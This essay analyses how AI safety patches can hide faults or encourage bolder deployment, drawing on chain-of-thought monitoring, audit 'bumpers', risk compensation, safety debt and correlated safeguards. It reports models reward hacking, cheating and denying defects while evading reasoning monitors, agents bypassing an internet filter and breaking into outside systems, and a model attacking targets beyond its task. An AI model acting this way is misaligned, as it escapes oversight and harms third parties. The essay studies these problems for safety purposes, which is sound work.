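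The essay is openly speculative, and it gives reasons to worry less about fitness-seekers than about schemers. Fitness-seekers share no long-term goal, developers could satisfy many of them without giving up much, and their misbehaviour is often easy to notice at first. But it may never be bad enough to make a developer stop and look for the cause. This seems especially likely if the developer trains away each visible instance as it appears.

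Some proposed remedies leave the fitness-seeking motive in place and try to make it less harmful. Developers could improve the reward signal for safety-relevant work late in training, since a fitness-seeker should adapt quickly to a better target. They could also describe the reward honestly, so that the model believes them when they ask for something new, or offer it what it wants in return for cooperation. Other remedies, such as inoculation prompting, try to stop the motive from arising. Redwood's essay also warns that fitness-seeking may be unstable. One instance of a model might adopt a more ambitious goal during use and pass it to others through shared memory, so tests before release might not reflect the model's later motives.

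### Keeping signals out of training

A developer can protect a check by never training on it. In the invented example, suppose she holds back a second check that is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently. After retraining, she has 100 models, 12 of them faulty. The second check flags 80% of the faulty models and 5% of the 88 sound ones. If she discards the flagged models, about 86 remain on average, of which 2.4, or 2.8%, are faulty. If retraining against the first check has also made the fault harder for the second to detect, so that it catches only 40% of faulty models, 7.9% of the remaining models are faulty. The second check helps in both cases, but it helps most when it examines something quite different from what the first check examines.

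The chain of thought is the signal developers most want to protect, because a monitor may detect a plan to cheat there before the model acts on it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training against such a monitor can leave the unwanted behaviour in place while making it harder to detect in the reasoning. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend against showing any of the chain of thought to automated graders, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

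OpenAI has broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case in which graders saw the reasoning during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. A single slip apparently does not always damage monitoring, but outsiders could assess this one only because OpenAI disclosed it.

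Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to preserve it as a warning sign. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* took some comfort from that limitation, because a model that can't shape its written reasoning at will is less able to hide things from a monitor. The outlook was worse by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability, how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become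 harder to monitor through their reasoning as capabilities improve.

If so, the warning sign will fade even if every developer follows the rule, and developers will need to measure how quickly that happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment.

### Bumpers

Another approach is to rely on many checks at once. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's research blog, compares them to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would run several largely independent audits during training, some of the model's internal workings and others of its behaviour under pressure, and would continue monitoring after release. If developers found a warning sign in an audit, they would look for the approximate cause, rewind training to before the problem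 appeared, change whatever seemed responsible and train again.

The rewinding is the important part for a patch because it is closer to discarding a faulty model than to retraining it until it passes. The essay recommends a response that treats the cause "rather than simply masking the first symptoms". Anthropic's example from its own work is limited. Audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly reduced it.

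The essay acknowledges that each time developers change the training because a model failed the audits, they select a little for models that can get past those audits. If the checks are excellent and varied, the essay considers it plausible that developers could repeat this loop thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds might be too many.

The chance that a passing model is faulty also depends on how common faulty models are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer keeps making fresh attempts and uses the check that catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 20% of attempts produce a faulty model, a model that passes has a 5% chance of being faulty, however many failed before it. If 90% of attempts do, the chance is 65%. A long run of failures suggests that the fault rate is high, so the developer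 should trust the eventual pass less.

Six such checks would reduce that 65% to under 0.1% if their errors were independent. They would also flag about a quarter of sound models at least once, so the developer would face many false alarms and might be tempted to explain them away. The essay therefore recommends testing the checks together, by having researchers who know all of them build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. The checks need work if the model passes, but catching it is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways.

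Anthropic's essay estimates that about half a dozen bumpers are needed, and limits the claim to early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. Much more capable systems might get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of internal monitoring, from probes of a model's internal activity to investigation by AI agents and a human response.

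Outsiders can also run some of the checks. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo, will have a team of six spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they do not get the employee-level access that Altman pledged.

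### The case for training on the signal

Developers still have good reason to train on a signal. Refusing to train against a known fault leaves users exposed to it, and rewinding months of work for every minor fault is impractical. Losing one check is usually acceptable when the fault involves no concealment and developers can measure it again in ordinary use, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in GPT-5.

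The chain of thought is a harder case, because developers rely on it to find faults they have not thought of yet. Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should nevertheless train models to keep it informative. Their reward does not come from a monitor. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The method then compares how probable an answer is after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all the chains for that prompt:

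reward = log (probability after its own chain / average probability after all chains)

In an invented example with four chains of thought, an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 0.98, which the method then divides by the length of the answer. If the probability is 0.3 after every chain, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help a reader predict the answer. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which answers follow a given chain of thought, since it could otherwise earn the reward by developing a private code.

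The researchers tried this on three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. Two had learned to misbehave without making it plain in their reasoning.

| Test model | Misbehaviour before and after | Share of it that a monitor caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tasks | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Denying product defects to customers | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

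Combining the columns shows that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programming attempts to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases involving a defect to 2%. The programming model also solved 48.6% of tasks correctly, up from 11.2%. Most of that gain came from the model writing different reasoning that led to honest solutions, so the training changed the behaviour as well as exposing it. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest attempts, compared with 3.9% for the full method.

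In the third model, training for brevity had shortened the reasoning and left out steps that a reader would need. The method recovered 56% of the lost quality on graduate-level science questions, 42% on a broad knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics, while keeping most of the reduction in length. *Monitorability Is Trainable* says the three models recovered "most or all" of what they had lost, which is generous given the last two figures. The method also helped when nothing had damaged the reasoning beforehand. On three safety benchmarks, it made monitors 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting unsafe answers.

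This approach puts training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI advised against in 2025. But the monitors that judge the result are not used in training, so they remain held-out tests, and the model gets no feedback on what a particular monitor misses. Given the evidence that reasoning will become harder to monitor anyway, applying no training pressure to it may be riskier. Anwar and colleagues worked with models whose faults were induced deliberately, and have not yet shown that the gains extend to faults that arise naturally in stronger models or survive further training.

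## Fixes that lead developers to deploy sooner or more boldly

A patch can work in every situation and hide nothing, yet still raise long-run risk if people respond to it by taking bigger chances. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a town might build more houses on a flood plain because a new levee protects it. Similarly, an AI developer who has fixed a failure might release the next model sooner, or trust it with more, which would offset some of the safety that the fix provided. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in AI. Economists have been measuring it in driving for fifty years and still disagree about its size.

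### Seat belts and racing cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* lists seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and found that they had saved no lives overall. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers in safer cars had taken more risks, which cancelled almost all of the gain.

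Road injuries, like any expected loss, depend on how likely an accident is and how much damage it does. A safety device reduces the damage in each accident, while careless driving makes accidents more likely. If a device makes each accident 10% less likely to injure the driver, accidents would have to increase by about 11% to cancel the benefit to the driver. The device does not protect people outside the car, so any increase in accidents leaves them worse off.

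On public roads the two factors are hard to separate because weather, traffic and the mix of drivers all change at once. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit therefore studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. As Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), they could watch the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong support for risk compensation. Its main estimate is that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, a figure quoted in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If accidents rise in proportion, drivers keep most of the benefit, because injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%.

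Other racing studies found larger effects or different victims. The blog post *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) quotes the abstract of a study by Pope and Tollison, whose data cover the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint for the driver's head and neck. They found that a major safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews, who don't wear the device. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One's safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which means that changes in driver behavior completely offset the benefit.

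The evidence from ordinary roads is weaker. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but much less than the gains from better engineering. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Garbacz changed his mind in later papers, after finding that deaths did not fall, and sometimes rose, as more people wore seat belts. But Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, explain that pattern better, arguing that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

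Cohen and Einav addressed this problem by using differences in when American states passed their seat belt laws. If belts made drivers careless, the laws should have led to more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They found no significant increase. They also estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's estimate was 5,536.

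The official estimate overstated how well seat belts worked on the road. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, blame studies that look only at crashes, because these miss how drivers' behavior affects the chance of a crash. Seat belts reduce deaths by an estimated 40–60% in crash-based studies, but by around 10% in studies of whole states. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that these studies estimate different quantities, and Cohen and Einav find a smaller gap when comparing more similar ones. Risk compensation is also only one possible reason for the gap. Another is that careful drivers are more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more protective than they are. The lack of extra pedestrian deaths suggests that this explains much of the gap. For early airbags and antilock brakes, though, Winston and Maheshri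 had found in earlier work with Fred Mannering that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit.

Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he adds that his critics accept the theory and dispute only how large the response is in particular cases. That seems a fair summary. Estimates range from almost no compensation to complete compensation, so we can't use the car studies to predict how AI developers will respond unless we know why the response varies.

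### Trammell's model of a developer

The economist Philip Trammell has suggested that people respond more to safety improvements when danger was keeping them from something they badly wanted. A racing driver who goes slightly faster has a noticeably better chance of winning, while a commuter only saves a few minutes. Trammell applied this idea in a model of an AI company, and the result is more extreme than most people expect.

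In the model, C stands for how capable the company's AI is, or how widely the company deploys it, and S is the amount of safety work. Other people do the safety work first, and the company then chooses C. The AI either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

P = exp(−C / S)

With no capability (C = 0), survival is certain. Survival becomes less likely as capability increases, but the drop is slower with more safety work (S). The risk depends only on the ratio of C to S, so if S doubles, the company can double C and run the same risk as before.

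Trammell sets the company's utility in a catastrophe at zero. If everyone survives, its utility is C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the AI. (One unit of C is, by definition, whatever adds one unit of utility.) The company therefore chooses C to maximise

(C + k) × exp(−C / S)

A small increase in C raises the first factor by a proportion 1 / (C + k) for each unit added, and lowers the second by a proportion 1 / S. The company should stop where these are equal, so C + k = S and

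C = S − k

Putting this into the formula for survival gives

P = exp(k / S − 1), when S is greater than k

If S is less than k, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using. The company chooses C = 0 and everyone survives.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If outside researchers doubled the safety work to S = 4 and the company left C at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 78%. But the company now prefers C = 3, which lowers the chance to 47%. This choice is rational for the company because it accepts more danger in return for a much more valuable product, and its expected utility rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

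This continues as long as the company can always gain something more from capability. If there is a limit, the company eventually reaches it, and from then on safety work can only make people safer. The last two columns of the table show what happens if C cannot exceed 3.

| Invented example, k = 1 | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
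| S = 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| S = 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| S = 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| S = 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |

With a limit, the chance of survival first falls and then rises as safety work increases. Trammell gives the example of aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so hardly anyone would die in a crash. Early safety improvements made flying worthwhile, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer without leading pilots to fly recklessly, because they had little to gain from it.

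The fall in survival depends on several assumptions. One is that k is positive, meaning the company prefers a world without its AI to a catastrophe. This seemingly responsible preference makes the company hold back at first, and safety work can then remove that restraint. If k is zero, survival stays at 37% however much safety work people do. If k is negative, meaning the company would rather risk everything than do without AI, safety work raises survival, but never above 37%.

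The formula for P also matters. Because P depends only on the ratio of C to S, doubling safety lets a company double capability without changing P. But some safety work makes a modest system much safer and does little for a very powerful one, so it gives the company less reason to move on to the powerful one. Many patches are probably of this kind, particularly those for products already in use. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 rollback could not bring forward the release of a model that hundreds of millions of people already had.

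Trammell also assumes that the company knows how safe its system is. If it believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses C = 2S − k, and with k = 1 and S = 2, the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. A patch that looks better on a benchmark than it is in use can do damage by causing this kind of overestimate, even if the patch itself is harmless. For the same reason, a patch that works better than the company thinks is especially valuable.

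Finally, the company in the model responds to a safety improvement at once. In practice, the bolder decisions usually come later, and people are safer in the meantime. The delay also makes the effect hard to detect. If release dates haven't changed a month after a researcher publishes a safety technique, that is very weak evidence that the technique won't lead to bolder decisions.

The model applies only to companies that are holding back because of safety concerns. If those concerns don't affect how fast a developer moves, a patch can't speed it up and only lowers risk. When Trammell published the model, he thought AI companies were fairly close to this situation. He expected that to change once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits but also posed large risks. He gives one possible early example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model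 on people's judgments of its answers. By making models more reliable, RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

It is also doubtful that companies weigh risk against benefit as the model assumes. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that does. It has sensible views on risk but has to hurry because a less careful competitor is close behind. But the essay predicts that many safety decisions will come from pressure by employees, regulators or the public, whose beliefs about risk may be quite different from the developer's. A company under such pressure will favour measures that satisfy its critics with little expense or disruption. It may then release a model when the complaints stop, even if the danger remains.

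### Legible and illegible problems

If complaints are what hold up a release, its timing depends heavily on which problems people can see. Wei Dai's essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well deploy one with an illegible problem because they don't know anything is wrong.

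Solving a legible problem, one that leaders understand well enough to delay deployment over, removes a reason to wait. Deployment then comes sooner, which leaves less time to deal with the illegible problems. Wei Dai concludes that, as far as extinction risk is concerned, work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value". Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Research on a problem can go from useful to harmful once leaders understand it, because solving it may then bring deployment forward while other problems remain illegible.

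The legible problems Wei Dai mentions include a model helping terrorists build biological weapons or announcing that it wants to wipe out humanity. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because most readers will not recognise them as problems, but Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists several. Human morality may be largely a product of competition for status, in which case an AI that faithfully follows it could do frightening things. Power granted by AI might corrupt the values of the people who hold it. AI systems might manipulate people without anyone intending it. Most of these problems have no benchmark, so a team of automated researchers like Anthropic's would have no score to improve.

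Commenters on the first essay attacked its premise that leaders would delay deployment because of safety problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that even a clear 20% chance of catastrophe would not stop a company with competitors. Wei Dai replied that the argument could be restated to cover only problems likely to hold up deployment. This keeps the logic intact but makes the claim much narrower. For example, OpenAI released its sycophantic update even though its own testers had said the model felt off, so at that time a fix for sycophancy would not have led to earlier deployment.

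A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the premise. Let h be the probability that leaders would wait until someone solved a legible problem. If they would wait, solving it now makes no difference to whether the problem exists at deployment, but it brings deployment forward and raises the risk from illegible problems by an amount a. If they would not wait, solving it removes a risk b and changes no dates. The change in risk is therefore

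h × a − (1 − h) × b

and the fix raises overall risk only if h is greater than b / (a + b). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legible problem would add 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and earlier deployment would add 2. The fix then does more harm than good only if leaders are at least 71% likely to wait. This leaves out any benefit that people get from the fix before then, and any harm from going without a useful AI for longer.

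Wei Dai anticipated another reply, from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. As the essay restates Christiano's defence of that work, solving legible problems can be a step towards solving illegible ones. Researchers may have to learn how to align the systems they have before they can align systems too capable for people to check. Wei Dai responds by asking whether some even less legible problems would be safer to work on. Some probably would be, but someone would also have to make progress on them. A commenter argued that problems become easier to study at about the time they become legible, because researchers can finally run experiments on them, and that this may be the worst time to stop.

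Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Wei Dai accepts, and it depends on the audience. A problem may be clear to researchers, vague to company leaders and unknown to legislators. Working on a problem that only some people recognise is often the best way to make others recognise it, because an experiment that produces the failure on demand is more persuasive than an essay. Failed fixes can help too. If researchers keep proposing defences against jailbreaks and others keep breaking them, policymakers have more reason to be cautious than before anyone tried. It would be a pity if researchers gave up this kind of work for fear that success would lead developers to deploy sooner or more boldly.

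The essay's most practical suggestion, which came from a discussion in its comments, would let developers keep fixing problems. Leaders could accept that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, and refuse to deploy just because no visible problems remain. At a company that did this, patches would no longer lead to earlier releases.

### The pauses of 2026

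When Wei Dai's essay appeared, there was little evidence on whether visible problems would stop a leading developer, but there is more now. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

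OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The clearest case of a visible problem stopping a release came a few days later. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

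The sceptics in the comments were too pessimistic, at least about OpenAI. Despite intense commercial pressure, the company gave up a planned release of its best model because of something it found in its own tests. Less encouragingly, most of the other pauses followed an incident that had already affected outsiders, perhaps because leaders see a problem much more clearly once it has embarrassed them.

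Other releases went ahead. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic described its pauses to some training and testing. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, after disclosing a fourth incident in which its models had hacked a real system. The pauses did not delay either model for long, if at all.

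Astra's release looks like risk compensation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task through software they relied on, without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On this test, OpenAI released a model that was more prone to do harm, but put it behind stronger safeguards. It probably would not have released Astra to the public without them. Whether users are safer than they would have been with the older model depends on how well the safeguards work, which AISI's figures don't measure.

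Most of the pauses lasted only a few weeks, which also matters for Wei Dai's argument. If an extra year would reduce the risk from illegible problems by 1 percentage point (an invented figure), two extra weeks would reduce it by about 0.04 points. With a legible risk of 5 points, as before, a fix that brought deployment forward by two weeks would do more harm than good only if leaders were more than 99% likely to wait.

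But the pauses may have been short because fixes were available. The relevant delay is how long they would have lasted without a fix, which could have been months or years. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a sensible policy, but it also illustrates Wei Dai's worry, since whoever supplies those safeguards in effect decides when training resumes. If OpenAI trains GPT-6.1 Astra until it stays within its scope on the company's tests, that will remove the main known obstacle to releasing it, and researchers will lose time they might have spent on problems the tests don't cover.

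The pauses also change how Trammell's model applies. He thought risk compensation would matter little while safety concerns were hardly slowing developers down. In 2026 those concerns did slow OpenAI and, to some extent, Anthropic, so a patch could now remove some of that restraint. The companies shouldn't be faulted for this, because a developer that stops when it sees a problem and sometimes restarts too early is still safer than one that never stops.

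It is unclear how long this restraint will last. In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Under that policy, a legible problem might stop Anthropic when it is well ahead but not when the race is close. A patch would let Anthropic deploy sooner in the first case, while in the second it would make a model safer that Anthropic was going to release anyway.

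## Postponed repairs and safeguards that fail together

Once a developer has patched a failure, she has less reason to hurry to fix its root cause. The complaints have died down and the next release is due, so she postpones the deeper repair. The delay does little harm if it lasts only a few months. It is more dangerous if the repair becomes harder the longer she waits, or if she comes to rely on several patches that share a weakness.

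### Safety debt

Programmers call this kind of postponed work technical debt. Ward Cunningham, a software developer, drew the comparison in 1992. He wrote that a little debt speeds up development as long as the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Otherwise, time spent on "not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt", as quoted in Cutter's profile *Ward Cunningham*.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning systems build up such debt especially easily. In well-organised ordinary code, an engineer can change one part and leave the rest alone, but a trained model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input can alter the effect of all the others. Quick corrections add to the problem. When a company needs a model for a slightly different task, the fast solution is to train a small second model that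 corrects the first one's output, and later perhaps a third that corrects the second. Each correction fits the errors of the model beneath it, so an engineer who improves the bottom model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They also mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system.

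Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. A developer can take on this debt deliberately by putting off safety work to release sooner. The debt can also grow when nobody postpones anything, because a more capable model may need better safeguards than the last one. Patches that work only on current models add to it, and Wallich and Douglas think developers often choose such measures.

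They give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt. AI capabilities and uses change unpredictably, so nobody knows how fast the debt will grow. Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, whereas a programmer with messy code at least knows that a rewrite is possible. Attackers and AI systems may look for the gaps and exploit them. Finally, the harm falls largely on third parties. This is probably the most important difference, because messy code slowed down Cunningham's programmers themselves, which gave them a reason to fix it.

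Safety evidence also goes out of date. A test result may no longer apply after the model gets further training, new tools or different users. If each major update has a 90% chance of leaving a result valid (an invented figure), the chance that it still holds after five updates is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. OpenAI's outlook on monitoring its models' reasoning worsened between March and November 2026, so a developer who based a safety case on the March finding would have needed new evidence within the year, even if she had made no mistakes.

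Wallich and Douglas propose that developers keep a safety debt register made up of "debt cards", each of which connects a safety claim to the evidence for it and to the organisation's decisions. This would make it harder to forget that a release depended on a temporary repair, but it wouldn't give anyone the time to make the permanent one.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, explain why organisations so often fail to find that time. In their model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it produces per hour, which they call its capability. A team that falls short of its target can work more hours or improve its capability. The effect of improvement lasts longer, but it can take months to show results, or years if the process is complex.

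Under pressure, people first cut their breaks and work overtime. When they can't work any more hours, they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once because capability doesn't fall right away. Later, as machines wear out and knowledge goes out of date, each hour produces less and the team misses its target again. Managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

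In a hypothetical example, a safety team works 40 hours a week. It spends 30 of them patching reported failures, at a rate of one an hour, and 10 improving its tests and tools, which is just enough to keep its capability steady. When the team moves 8 of those 10 hours to patching, its capability starts to fall by 3% a week.

| Invented example | Patches that week | Total so far | Total under the old schedule |
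|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 38.0 | 38 | 30 |
| Week 8 | 30.7 | 274 | 240 |
| Week 9 | 29.8 | 304 | 270 |
| Week 12 | 27.2 | 388 | 360 |
| Week 18 | 22.6 | 535 | 540 |

By week 9 the team is patching fewer failures a week than before the change, but until week 18 its total is still higher than it would have been under the old schedule. A manager who reviews the first 12 weeks sees an 8% increase and, on those figures, has good reason to keep the new schedule.

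Managers can also misread where the early gain came from. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and increases the pressure. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting time spent on improvement. The manager sees the six-hour gain and concludes that people had been slacking, so she overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, she is likely to blame the workers again, because the maintenance was skipped months earlier and she never saw it happen.

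The field evidence comes mainly from manufacturing. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines two improvement programmes led by the same executive in a division of an American carmaker, drawing on 64 interviews with 56 people. One programme cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other, which aimed to speed up product development, achieved few of its objectives. Engineers were supposed to document their designs in a shared library so that others could reuse them, but this took time they needed to meet launch dates, and many of them skipped it. Managers blamed a lack of discipline. None of the engineers interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their work. The researchers deliberately chose a dramatic success and a dramatic failure, so the study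 illustrates the trap well but can't show how common it is.

There is also evidence that organisations can escape the trap of postponing maintenance. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet had 10–15% less uptime. Its mechanics' time was taken up by breakdowns that planned maintenance would have prevented. Du Pont developed a training game that let staff experience the trap in a few hours, and plants that joined the programme did more planned maintenance. Their maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants outside the programme rose by 7%. At a BP refinery in Ohio that adopted the same approach, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team there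 spent two weeks and $5,000 solving a problem that its members had known how to solve for eight years.

These comparisons are observational, and plants with keener managers may have joined Du Pont's programme first. BP also announced during the period that it would close the refinery, which gave the staff who stayed a separate, strong motive to improve it. Still, costs at the refinery rose at first, as the model predicts, and a less patient company might have abandoned the effort at that point.

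AI safety teams look vulnerable to the same trap. A jailbreak spreading online is visible and urgent, and a patch for it shows results within days. A weakness in the training process is harder to see, and work on it may fail. But the trap depends on a shortage of staff time, which automated patching could relieve. Much would then depend on how the company used the time it saved. In the successful programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often set aside the freed resources for further improvement. Du Pont, by contrast, made company-wide staff cuts that limited its programme's growth.

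### Safeguards with a common weakness

A developer who keeps adding patches may feel safe because if one fails, another should catch the problem. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it works well when the safeguards fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would then all fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause, such as a gap in the data that all three were trained on. The common cause occurs 5% of the time and defeats all three at once. The rest of the time, each safeguard fails for reasons of its own with a probability of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. For n safeguards,

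probability that all fail = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ

With three safeguards this comes to about 5%, fifty times the figure for independent ones. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

| Invented example: each safeguard fails 10% of the time | Independent | A tenth of failures from a common cause | Half of failures from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 safeguard | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 safeguards | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
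| 3 safeguards | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 6 safeguards | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Even in the last column, adding a second imperfect safeguard cuts the risk nearly in half, which is an excellent result for an easy patch. But the third reduces it very little, and the next three hardly at all. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce the risk far more, from 5% to about 2.5%. A less reliable safeguard can also be the better choice if it works differently. If the third safeguard failed 30% of the time but independently of the other two, all three would fail together only 1.6% of the time.

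Improving one safeguard can make the combination worse. Sculley and colleagues point this out for groups of models that vote on an answer, and the same is true of filters. In another invented example, two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 10 attacks get past both. A developer retrains one filter so that it misses only 60, but the other filter also misses 20 of those. Twice as many attacks now get past both filters, even though the retrained filter is better on its own.

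Anthropic's security incidents of 2026 come close to a real example of safeguards failing from a common cause. A configuration error left the models online and also made their instructions false. The false instructions gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated and probably weakened their restraint.

### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) asked how far this problem affects the main methods for aligning AI. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, or conditions that might defeat those techniques. They used the research literature, rather than new experiments, to judge which failure modes threaten which techniques.

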